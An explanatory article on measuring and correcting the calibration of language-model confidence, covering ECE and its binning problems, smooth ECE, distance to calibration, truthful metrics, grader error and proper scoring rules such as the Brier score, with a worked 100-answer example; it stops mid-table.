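# Calibrating the confidence of language models: how it is measured, how it is corrected after training, and why robustness is not enough

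## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated?

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by making these predictions one small piece at a time. Some of its answers are wrong, and these tend to read as fluently as the right ones. Researchers therefore attach a *confidence* to each answer, a number from 0 to 1 interpreted as the probability that the answer is correct. The model is *calibrated* when these numbers match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

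The idea of calibration comes from forecasting. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. Machine learning researchers applied the idea to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. A classifier computes a probability for every category, so its confidence is easy to find. Confidence is harder to find for free text, which has no such list. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, point out that many different strings can express one answer, that nobody can list all the possible strings, and that later stages of training often skew the probabilities of individual words. Researchers therefore have to decide how to obtain a language model's confidence before they can check whether it is calibrated.

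### The definition

Perfect calibration is the condition

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every value p that the confidence takes.

The vertical bar means "given that". For a calibrated model, the fraction of correct answers among all those with confidence p must equal p. A model is *overconfident* if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and *underconfident* if its average confidence is lower.

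Calibration is a property of groups of answers. One wrong answer at confidence 0.8 doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, because a fifth of such answers should be wrong. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, stress that the definition depends on which questions are included. Strictly speaking, then, a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of question, such as trivia or school mathematics. A model can also be calibrated over a large set of questions but poorly calibrated on a small part of it. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, give the example of a program that predicts disease risk, which may be calibrated over the whole population but badly calibrated for the few patients with a particular medical history.

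The same survey notes that two forecasters can give different chances of rain for tomorrow and both be perfectly calibrated. Suppose one says 60% and the other says 30%. They have grouped tomorrow with different collections of days, and it rains on 60% of the days in the first collection and 30% of those in the second. Similarly, two methods of reading confidence from one language model can disagree about an answer and both be calibrated.

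Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong answer on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence in one finished response from confidence that the model will solve the question. If a model solves a question on 70% of attempts, the ideal confidence for the question is 0.7, but the ideal confidence for any one finished response is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Most work on calibration concerns the finished response, and "confidence" normally refers to confidence in that response unless otherwise specified.

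### Where the number comes from

Models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i.

If the logits for the letters A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and we ignore all other tokens, the probabilities are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Adding 5 to all four logits would not change these probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. The *log-odds* of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1.1 at 0.75 and about 2.9 at 0.95, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. With only two options, the log-odds of one option equals its logit minus the other's. Several of the corrections for bad confidence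 work on the log-odds scale.

**Token probability** is the most direct source of confidence. The answer to a multiple-choice question is one letter, so the softmax probability of that letter can serve as the confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, took the log-probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. This method requires access to the model's probabilities and works poorly for open questions. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and Nakkiran and colleagues note that it is unclear how to combine the probabilities of separate tokens into confidence in the meaning. One solution, which Steyvers and colleagues used for short trivia answers, is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the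 probability of "true" as the confidence.

**Stated confidence** (or verbalized confidence) is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. The reply may be a percentage or a phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt with ten phrases, from "No chance" for 0.0–0.1 to "Almost certain" for 0.9–1.0. Stated confidence can be collected through any chat window, without access to the model's internals. But the reply is generated text, and no mechanism ties it to the model's underlying probabilities.

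**Agreement among repeated samples** is a third option. If you ask the same question ten times and seven of the ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. Open questions also require a way to decide which answers agree. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to reduce each response to a short answer, then take the share of the most common one, which is usually called *semantic confidence*. This method requires generating several full answers to every question. Consistency also does not guarantee correctness, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) mentions. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception can repeat it in every sample.

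**A separate predictor** can also supply the number. Researchers train a second model, usually much smaller, to predict whether the answer is right, based on either the output text or the language model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes to produce a token). A simple predictor that uses activations is called a *probe*. Yang and colleagues found that running their probes took less computation than generating a single token. But training probes requires questions with known answers, and reading activations requires access to the model's internals.

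No single source of confidence is best in every case. Yang and colleagues compared several methods of estimating how likely a model was to solve a question, using seven question sets. Probes generally did best for two of the three models, and stated confidence did best for the third. The results also depend on the question set, including its language. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested models on AfriMMLU, which consists of exam questions that professionals translated from English into African languages. On the same questions, stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probability in the African languages but not in English.

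### A hundred answers

Take an imaginary model that has answered 100 questions and used only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| All | 100 | 72 | 72% |

(Twenty answers are too few to pin down an accuracy in real life. The example treats the fractions as exact.)

The average confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.72, so the model is overconfident by 9 percentage points. A *reliability diagram* shows where the overconfidence occurs, which the average does not. It plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. This model's point at confidence 0.55 is on the diagonal, the one at 0.75 is slightly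 below it, at an accuracy of 0.70, and the one at 0.95 is well below it, at 0.80. The largest group of answers, the 50 at 0.95, is also the furthest from the diagonal. Researchers often summarize the diagram with one number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

When people say that a model "knows what it knows", they conflate three properties. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the actual confidence values. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Calibration* is how closely the confidence values match accuracy. A model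 can have any one of these properties without the other two.

A model can be accurate without being calibrated. If it answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly but assigns a confidence of 0.60 to every answer, it is badly underconfident. Because every answer has the same score, the scores also can't be used to identify the five wrong answers.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Grimbly describes a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but most of its answers are wrong and the confidence doesn't show which. The imaginary model above could be calibrated in the same way by reporting 0.72 a hundred times.

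A model can discriminate perfectly, giving every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one, and still be poorly calibrated. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers, a wrong one at 0.90 confidence and a right one at 0.99. The average confidence is almost 0.95, but half the answers are wrong.

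In real models too, two measures of confidence can discriminate equally well but differ in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares two confidences for the same forecasting model, one from a probe on its activations and one that the model states. They ranked forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe's confidences were close to the rates at which the forecasts came true, but forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 came true only 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44% of the time.

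*Robustness* is a separate property, the stability of a model's output when someone rewords, perturbs or attacks the input without changing the right answer. This definition doesn't cover how often the stable answer is right or how confident the model is in it.

*Post-hoc calibration* corrects a model's confidence after training without changing its weights. People usually fit the correction on a *calibration set* of held-out questions with known answers. For the model above, a crude correction would be a lookup table that replaces 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.75 with 0.70.

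### Why it matters

Confidence is mostly useful for making decisions, and a decision usually involves a threshold. Gopalan and Hu use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9, the best rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone with a calibrated forecast can apply that rule directly, even if the forecast is rather uninformative. If the forecast is miscalibrated, 10% is no longer the right threshold, and they can't work out the right one from the forecast alone.

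For a language model, the equivalent decision is whether to answer or abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes scoring tests so that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold stated in the instructions. At confidence p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Of the hundred answers, only the 50 at confidence 0.95 are above the threshold. If the model were right on 95% of these, it would earn 25 points on average. But 40 are right and 10 are wrong, for a total of −50. If its confidence had been 0.80, its real accuracy on those questions, it would have abstained and scored 0.

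Sending hard cases to a person works the same way. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the model answers when its corrected confidence reaches a threshold and a human takes the case otherwise. With the raw confidences above and a threshold of 0.9, the model would answer half the questions itself, and its operator would expect two or three errors among them but get ten. Discrimination matters at least as much here, since a model that always reports 0.72 can only answer all the questions or send them all to a human. The stakes are higher when the model is an agent that takes many steps on its own because, as Hu and colleagues argue, a bad decision about whether to act, check or ask for help affects every later step.

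People reading a model's answer normally see no numerical measure of its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, models now several generations old, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. On the multiple-choice questions, readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised their trust without making them better at spotting errors. Matching the wording to the model's confidence ("I am not sure the answer is…") improved the readers' estimates, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews other experiments with similar results.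 In one, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better overall because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

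## How is calibration error computed, and how far can the number be trusted?

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), you sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where n is the total number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. The imaginary model with 100 answers has gaps of 0.15, 0.05 and 0 at its three levels of confidence, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.09. Some papers multiply by 100. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, give one model an ECE of 23.53, which is 0.2353 on the scale used above.

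Several other measures start from the same bins and combine the gaps differently.

| Measure | What it does with the gaps | The 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Averages their sizes, weighted by number of answers | 0.09 |
| Root-mean-square (RMS) error | Squares them, averages, then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more | 0.11 |
| Maximum error | Keeps only the largest, however few answers are in that bin | 0.15 |
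| Average overconfidence | Keeps the sign, so opposite gaps cancel | +0.09 |

Other variants change the bins. If a model gives most of its answers a confidence close to 1, most bins of equal width are nearly empty. The adaptive calibration error (ACE) instead uses bins that each hold the same number of answers, so they are narrower where answers are dense. For questions with fixed options, class-wise error compares the probability that the model gave to option A on every question with how often A was right, does the same for B, C and D, and averages the results. It therefore also counts errors in the probabilities of options that the model didn't choose.

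It isn't always clear which gaps were averaged to produce a published number. With the same bins, RMS error can't be lower than ECE. But *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.317 and an RMS error of 0.071 for one small model on the same multilingual exam questions, so the two numbers can't be averages of the same gaps.

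ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose the imaginary model had got 15 of its 20 answers at confidence 0.55 right, instead of 11. It would then be underconfident by 0.20 in that group. Its ECE would rise from 0.09 to 0.13, while its average overconfidence would fall from 0.09 to 0.05. Someone who saw only the ECE might conclude that the model needed to lower its confidence in every group, which would make the 0.55 group even more underconfident. So it's worth reporting average confidence minus accuracy beside the ECE.

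### What goes wrong with bins

Wide bins can make calibration look better than it is, because gaps of opposite sign cancel within a bin. If all the altered model's answers fell in one bin, the model's ECE would be 0.05, equal to its average overconfidence, although the gaps at the three confidence levels would be as large as before.

Chance tends to raise the measured ECE, even for a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.5, the share that are right will differ from 0.5 by about 0.04 on average. With 10 answers, the average gap is about 0.12. Because ECE uses the absolute size of each bin's gap, gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten bins has an expected ECE of about 0.03. With 100 answers, the expected ECE is about 0.10.

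The 100 imaginary answers are a useful warning. If they were real data, a perfectly calibrated model with the same three groups would score about 0.05 on average, which is more than half of the measured 0.09. (There would still be good evidence of overconfidence, since the model made ten errors at confidence 0.95, where a calibrated model would make two or three.)

Narrower bins reduce cancellation but leave fewer answers in each bin, so no number of bins avoids both problems. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies in which changing the number of bins could change which of two models looked better calibrated.

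The exact ECE, which theorists use, avoids bins by comparing each distinct confidence value with the accuracy at that value. But it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in confidence can cause a huge change in the result. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and it gives all of them confidence 0.5. Its exact ECE is 0. If the wrong answers move to 0.499 and the right ones to 0.501, no confidence changes by more than 0.001, but accuracy is now 0% at 0.499 and 100% at 0.501, and the ECE rises to 0.499. If anything, the new confidences are more useful, because they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

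Binned ECE also has this problem, since its value here depends on whether the number of bins is even or odd. An even number of equal-width bins puts a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two groups and gives an ECE of about 0.5. An odd number puts both groups in the middle bin and gives an ECE of 0.

The exact ECE is also often impossible to estimate in practice. Two questions rarely get identical token probabilities, so each answer tends to be the only one at its confidence value. The accuracy at that value is then either 0 or 1, which is almost useless for judging calibration.

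### Distance to calibration

Błasiok and colleagues went back a step and asked what a calibration measure should be measuring. Their answer is the *distance to calibration*, the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model perfectly calibrated:

distance(f) = min over all perfectly calibrated g of the average of |f(x) − g(x)|

where f(x) is the model's confidence on question x and g(x) is the alternative confidence. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501 the distance is at most 0.001, since moving everything back to 0.5 restores perfect calibration.

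For the 100 answers, the distance from calibration is 0.09. Replacing 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.75 with 0.70 makes the model calibrated and changes its confidences by 0.09 on average. No smaller average change is enough, because calibrated confidences must average 0.72, the model's accuracy, and they now average 0.81.

The distance defines calibration error well but is hard to compute. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that finding it exactly is NP-hard in general (no known method does it efficiently for large problems), although efficient approximations exist. Estimating it from samples is also difficult, because the number needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, and a language model can receive a practically unlimited number of different questions.

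The distance depends on the questions themselves, but nearly all calibration measures use only a list of confidences and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues show that two situations can produce identical lists but have quite different distances, for example on the order of 0.01 in one and 0.1 in the other. A measure based on such a list can therefore only put limits on the distance.

The simplest way to get an upper limit is to add the bin width to the binned ECE. With ten equal bins, the limit for the 100 answers would be 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19. This limit is safe but not very informative, and it doesn't account for chance in a small sample. Narrower bins reduce the added width but make the binned ECE noisier. Błasiok and colleagues also recommend shifting all the bin boundaries together by a random amount, so that the result doesn't depend on where one boundary falls.

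### Smoothing instead of binning

The *smooth calibration error* removes the sudden jumps. Write c for the confidence of an answer and y for its outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The definition is

smooth calibration error = max over w of the average of w(c) × (y − c)

where w assigns each confidence value a weight between −1 and 1, and the weight can't change faster than the confidence does. Without that last restriction the formula would give the exact ECE, since you could choose a weight of +1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident. With the restriction, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002. The smooth calibration error in that example is therefore about 0.0005, compared with an ECE of 0.499.

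This measure is always within a factor of two of the *lower distance*, a version of the distance to calibration that uses only confidences and outcomes. However, it requires some computation (Błasiok and colleagues solve a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem) and has no matching diagram.

The lack of a diagram may sound minor, but Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, suspect that it is part of the reason why researchers kept using binned ECE. Their own measure, smooth ECE, comes with one. It replaces each answer's place in a bin with a bell curve centred on the answer's confidence:

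smECE(σ) = ∫₀¹ |(1/n) Σᵢ K(t, cᵢ) × (yᵢ − cᵢ)| dt

K is the bell curve and σ is its width, or *bandwidth*. At each point t between 0 and 1, the formula adds up the errors of nearby answers, giving closer answers more weight. It then takes the absolute value of each sum and adds these values up across the whole scale. Ordinary bell curves would extend past 0 and 1, so the method folds the part outside that range back inside.

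The bandwidth σ plays the same role as bin width. A very small one brings back the problem with the exact ECE, while a very large one lets distant errors cancel. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the σ at which smECE(σ) equals σ. Only one such value exists, because smECE(σ) never rises as σ grows. Binary search finds it quickly, so users don't have to set anything by hand. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, the result is about 0.02.

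If d is the lower distance, smooth ECE always lies between d/2 and 2√d. These limits are uneven. A smooth ECE of 0.05 guarantees that the lower distance is at most 0.10, but it could be as small as 0.0006. A low value is good evidence of calibration, then, while a moderately high one leaves more doubt about how much the confidences would have to change. (All of this concerns the true value, which a finite sample only estimates.)

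For the 100 answers, smooth ECE and smooth calibration error are both 0.09, the same as ECE. The gaps all run in the same direction, so none cancel out and the choice of measure hardly matters. The measures differ when overconfidence and underconfidence occur close together. In a demonstration by Błasiok and Nakkiran, one set of predictions had an ECE of 0.161 with 15 bins and a smooth ECE of 0.138 ± 0.016.

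Nakkiran and colleagues used smooth ECE for the semantic confidence of language models. Their diagrams also include a histogram of the confidences and a cross at the average confidence and accuracy, which shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average. Smoothing is not always better than binning. If a model can only choose among ten levels of confidence, Błasiok and Nakkiran consider it reasonable to give each level its own bin. Large test sets can also be a problem for the software. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports cutting its test data to 5,000 points because of memory limits before drawing the smooth diagrams.

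The name "smooth ECE" can also cause confusion, because *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) uses it for a different measure, with a fixed bandwidth of 0.01. Software may differ as well. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.997, a smooth ECE of 0.396 and an AUROC of 0.5 for one combination of model and method. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the confidences didn't rank right above wrong or the reverse. With an ECE that high, almost all the confidences must then have been at one end of the scale and almost all the outcomes at the other. Smoothing can't shrink errors that all point the same way, so the smooth ECE as defined above should also have been about 0.997. The software seems to have computed something else.

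### Can a forecaster score better by lying?

Suppose the true chance of a right answer varies between 1/3 and 2/3 from question to question, and a forecaster knows and reports each of these chances. Nearly all the reported values are different, so the exact ECE compares each with a single outcome and comes out at 1/3 or more. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time gets an ECE close to 0, given enough questions.

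In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) call a measure *truthful* if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error on a random sample. ECE, binned ECE, smooth calibration error and distance to calibration are not truthful. On any sample, replacing every forecast with the average forecast either lowers these errors or leaves them unchanged. This matters if a developer uses calibration error to choose between models, because a model can easily get a low score by giving every answer the same confidence.

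Hartline and colleagues propose the *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB), which they prove to be truthful. You pick a boundary q at random between 0 and 1, and split the answers into those with confidence below q and those with confidence at or above it. In each of the two bins you add up c − y over all the answers and square the total. ATB is the sum of the two squares, divided by n² and averaged over all possible boundaries:

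ATB = average over q of (1/n²) × [(Σ of c − y where c < q)² + (Σ of c − y where c ≥ q)²]

For the 100 answers, the totals of c − y are 7.5 at confidence 0.95, 1.5 at 0.75 and 0 at 0.55. A boundary between 0.75 and 0.95 gives 7.5² + 1.5² = 58.5. Any other boundary puts both nonzero totals on the same side and gives 9² = 81. The average is 0.2 × 58.5 + 0.8 × 81 = 76.5, so ATB is 76.5/10,000, or 0.00765. Its square root, 0.087, is on roughly the same scale as ECE.

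The proof that ATB is truthful uses the fact that the variance of a sum of independent outcomes equals the sum of their variances. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities p therefore has an expected ATB of Σp(1 − p)/n², wherever the boundary between the bins falls. Moving answers from one bin to the other can't reduce this amount, and any bias in the forecasts adds to it. The usual binned errors lack this property because they divide by the number of answers in each bin, so a forecaster can reduce the effect of chance by putting all the answers in one bin.

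ATB is quick to compute, since most of the work is sorting the answers, but the result is hard to interpret because it is on a squared scale and even a perfect forecaster doesn't get zero on a finite sample. With true probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55 for the three groups of answers, the expected ATB of such a forecaster would be about 0.0019. The independence assumption is also restrictive. A test set with several questions about one passage may violate it, because a model that misreads the passage can get all of them wrong.

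### An estimate that errs on the low side

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that no unbiased estimator of ECE exists, even in a very simple setting. Binned ECE tends to be too high because it uses the same answers twice, first to estimate the accuracy in each bin and then to measure the gap. Their estimator, V-ECE, uses different answers for the two steps and tends to be too low.

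V-ECE divides the answers into five parts. It fits a correction for the confidences on four parts, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. Each held-out answer contributes c − y if the correction lowers its confidence and y − c if the correction raises it, regardless of the correction's size. The estimate is the average of these contributions.

Of the 50 answers at confidence 0.95, 80% are right, so the true gap is 0.15. A correction that lowers their confidence, whether to 0.80 or to 0.90, gives an average contribution of 0.15, and one that mistakenly raises it gives −0.15. At confidence 0.55, where the model is calibrated, the average contribution is 0 either way. A bad correction can therefore lower the expected estimate but never raise it above the true calibration error, though any single estimate can still be too high by chance.

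Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on simulated outcomes, for which they knew the true error. They took the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers, learned how accuracy varied with confidence, and then drew new outcomes at random from the learned pattern. Most estimators that fitted and measured on the same answers were too high in 69% to 98% of the draws, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. The median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true error.

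With two classes, the relevant case for right and wrong answers, ECE with equal-count bins was statistically as accurate as the default version of V-ECE. Estimators that reuse the answers also ranked models by calibration error better than V-ECE did. The classifiers tested worked on tabular data and most were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so it is unclear how the methods compare on language models with errors of 0.1 or 0.2.

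V-ECE takes only about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 answers on a laptop. But a low estimate doesn't show that a model is well calibrated, since the fitted correction may have missed some of the error. V-ECE is therefore most useful for showing that a model is miscalibrated. It can also estimate overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which ordinary ECE can't.

### When the grader makes mistakes

All of these methods assume that someone knows which answers are right. For free text, researchers often leave this judgment to another language model, which makes errors of its own. Suppose that a grader marks a share a of the right answers as wrong, and a share b of the wrong answers as right. If the true accuracy in a bin is A, the measured accuracy is

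A × (1 − a) + (1 − A) × b

If a strict grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, the measured accuracies for the 100 answers fall from 80%, 70% and 55% to 73%, 64.5% and about 52%. The ECE rises from 0.09 to about 0.15, although the model hasn't changed.

A lenient grader distorts the results differently. If it accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones, the ECE barely changes, to 0.084, but the average overconfidence drops from 0.09 to less than 0.01. The model appears overconfident at the 0.95 confidence level and underconfident at the two lower levels, although it is actually slightly overconfident at one of those and calibrated at the other.

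You can correct for the grader's mistakes by grading a sample of answers by hand to estimate a, the share of correct answers it rejects, and b, the share of wrong answers it accepts. The true accuracy is then (measured accuracy − b)/(1 − a − b). Asking more questions doesn't help, because the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new ones. The correction only works if the error rates are similar at all levels of confidence, and they may not be. If the grader and the model both reproduce a popular misconception, the grader will accept the wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence.

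The experiments by Wang and colleagues give some idea of how common such mistakes are in the hardest kind of grading, where the grader has to check a claim without a reference answer. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the relevant claims a checker finds with how often its verdicts are correct. On a set of scientific claims, their best system using GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.72 on true claims and 0.62 on false ones. On a set that required combining several facts, the scores were 0.52 on true claims and 0.76 on false ones. Comparing a short answer with a known correct one is much easier, and newer models should do better at both tasks, but these error rates are large enough to obscure a difference of a few hundredths in ECE.

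### What a calibration report should state

An ECE of 0.04 could be due to chance alone with a few hundred answers, but could be clear evidence of miscalibration with 50,000. A report should therefore give the number of answers, along with the number and type of bins, or the bandwidth and software if it uses smoothing. It should also include average confidence and accuracy, which take up little space and show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall.

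The report should also include an interval from resampling, usually the *bootstrap*. You draw n answers at random from the original n, allowing repeats, and recompute the error. You do this perhaps a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results show how much the error might vary with a different sample. If the test has several answers to each question, you should resample whole questions, because answers to the same question aren't independent.

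The bootstrap doesn't remove the upward bias of binned ECE, but a simulation can show how large that bias might be. The simulation keeps the model's confidences, draws random outcomes as if the model were perfectly calibrated (so that an answer at 0.8 is right with probability 0.8), and computes the ECE. Repeating this many times shows the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance, which is about 0.05 for the 100 answers.

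For free-text answers, the report should say who or what graded them and how often the grader agreed with people on a hand-checked sample. It should also show the reliability diagram with the number of answers at each confidence level, so readers can see whether a large gap comes from thousands of answers or only a few.

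## What does calibration error leave out?

The imaginary model with 100 answers could bring its ECE down to 0 by reporting 0.72, its overall accuracy, every time. Replacing 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.75 with 0.70 would also bring it to 0, but only this correction helps anyone decide which answers to use. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining earns 0, so that answering has a positive expected score only when confidence is above 0.75. With a constant 0.72, the model never answers and scores 0. With the corrected confidences, it answers the 50 questions at 0.80, gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and scores 10.

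AUROC does separate these two cases. The model has 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which make 72 × 28 = 2,016 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 909 pairs, and the two tie in 688. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (909 + 344)/2,016, or about 0.62. The corrected confidences have the same AUROC, because the correction keeps the answers in the same order. A constant confidence of 0.72 ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

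AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it can't detect miscalibration. You could report both ECE and AUROC, but then it's unclear how to choose between a model with the better ECE and one with the better AUROC. Proper scoring rules measure both calibration and discrimination in one number.

### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty to each answer, based on its confidence and on whether it was right. The rule is *strictly proper* if reporting the true probability gives a lower expected penalty than reporting any other number. Two strictly proper rules are common. With c for confidence and y for the outcome (1 or 0), as before, they are

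Brier score = average of (c − y)²

log loss = average of −ln(c) if the answer is right, or −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong

If the true probability is p, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which equals (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is zero only when c = p, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model reports p. The squaring matters because, if the penalty were the distance between c and y, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best to report 1.

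The two rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident errors. The Brier penalty for a single answer never exceeds 1, while log loss has no upper limit. Under log loss, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3.0 at confidence 0.95, 6.9 at 0.999, and infinite at 1.

### What the Brier score is made of

Put the answers into groups with the same confidence. Write cₖ for the confidence of group k, aₖ for its accuracy, nₖ for its size, and a for the overall accuracy. The Brier score is then the sum of three parts, a result that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits to Murphy in 1973:

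Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first part is *reliability*, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Despite the name, lower is better. The second is *resolution*, which is large when some groups are much more accurate than others. The third is *uncertainty*, which depends only on the overall accuracy and equals the Brier score of a forecaster who always reports that accuracy.

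For the 100 answers, this gives

0.2045 = 0.0120 − 0.0091 + 0.2016

The constant forecaster has a Brier score of 0.2016, so the raw confidences are slightly worse than a constant. They carry some information, but their overconfidence raises the score by more than that information lowers it. In general, confidences beat the constant only if their resolution is larger than their reliability term. Correcting them removes the reliability term and lowers the Brier score to 0.1925. The remaining score is the average of aₖ(1 − aₖ), the randomness left within each group. According to *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026), Sanders separated this quantity from reliability before anyone split it into uncertainty and resolution.

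Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper scoring rule can be decomposed this way. For log loss, the 100 answers give 0.643 = 0.072 − 0.022 + 0.593, and the constant again scores better than the raw confidences.

The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence on four-option questions, notes that someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. That is better than the 0.1925 of the corrected model above, which gets 72% of its questions right. The guesser scores better because it is wrong 75% of the time, which makes its outcomes slightly more predictable than the model's. The safest comparisons are therefore between different confidences attached to the same answers, or between each model and its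 own constant forecaster.

The Brier score needs no bins, but splitting it into parts usually does, because confidences rarely repeat in practice. The parts then depend on bin width and chance, as binned ECE does.

Even so, the split can expose a bad correction. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a published finding about image classifiers that one version of histogram binning (replacing each probability with the observed frequency in its bin) had the lowest calibration error. Averaged over seven classifiers on images in 100 categories, the method cut the calibration part of the Brier score from 0.039 to 0.003 on Resin's scale, but the total rose from 0.327 to 0.865. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, because the method adjusts each category separately and can change which one has the highest probability. The original study had reported neither accuracy nor a proper score.

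Language models show a milder version of this conflict. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three sources of confidence on 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models. Its probe predicted whether repeated samples would disagree.

| Source of confidence | ECE (10 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
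| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.1465 |

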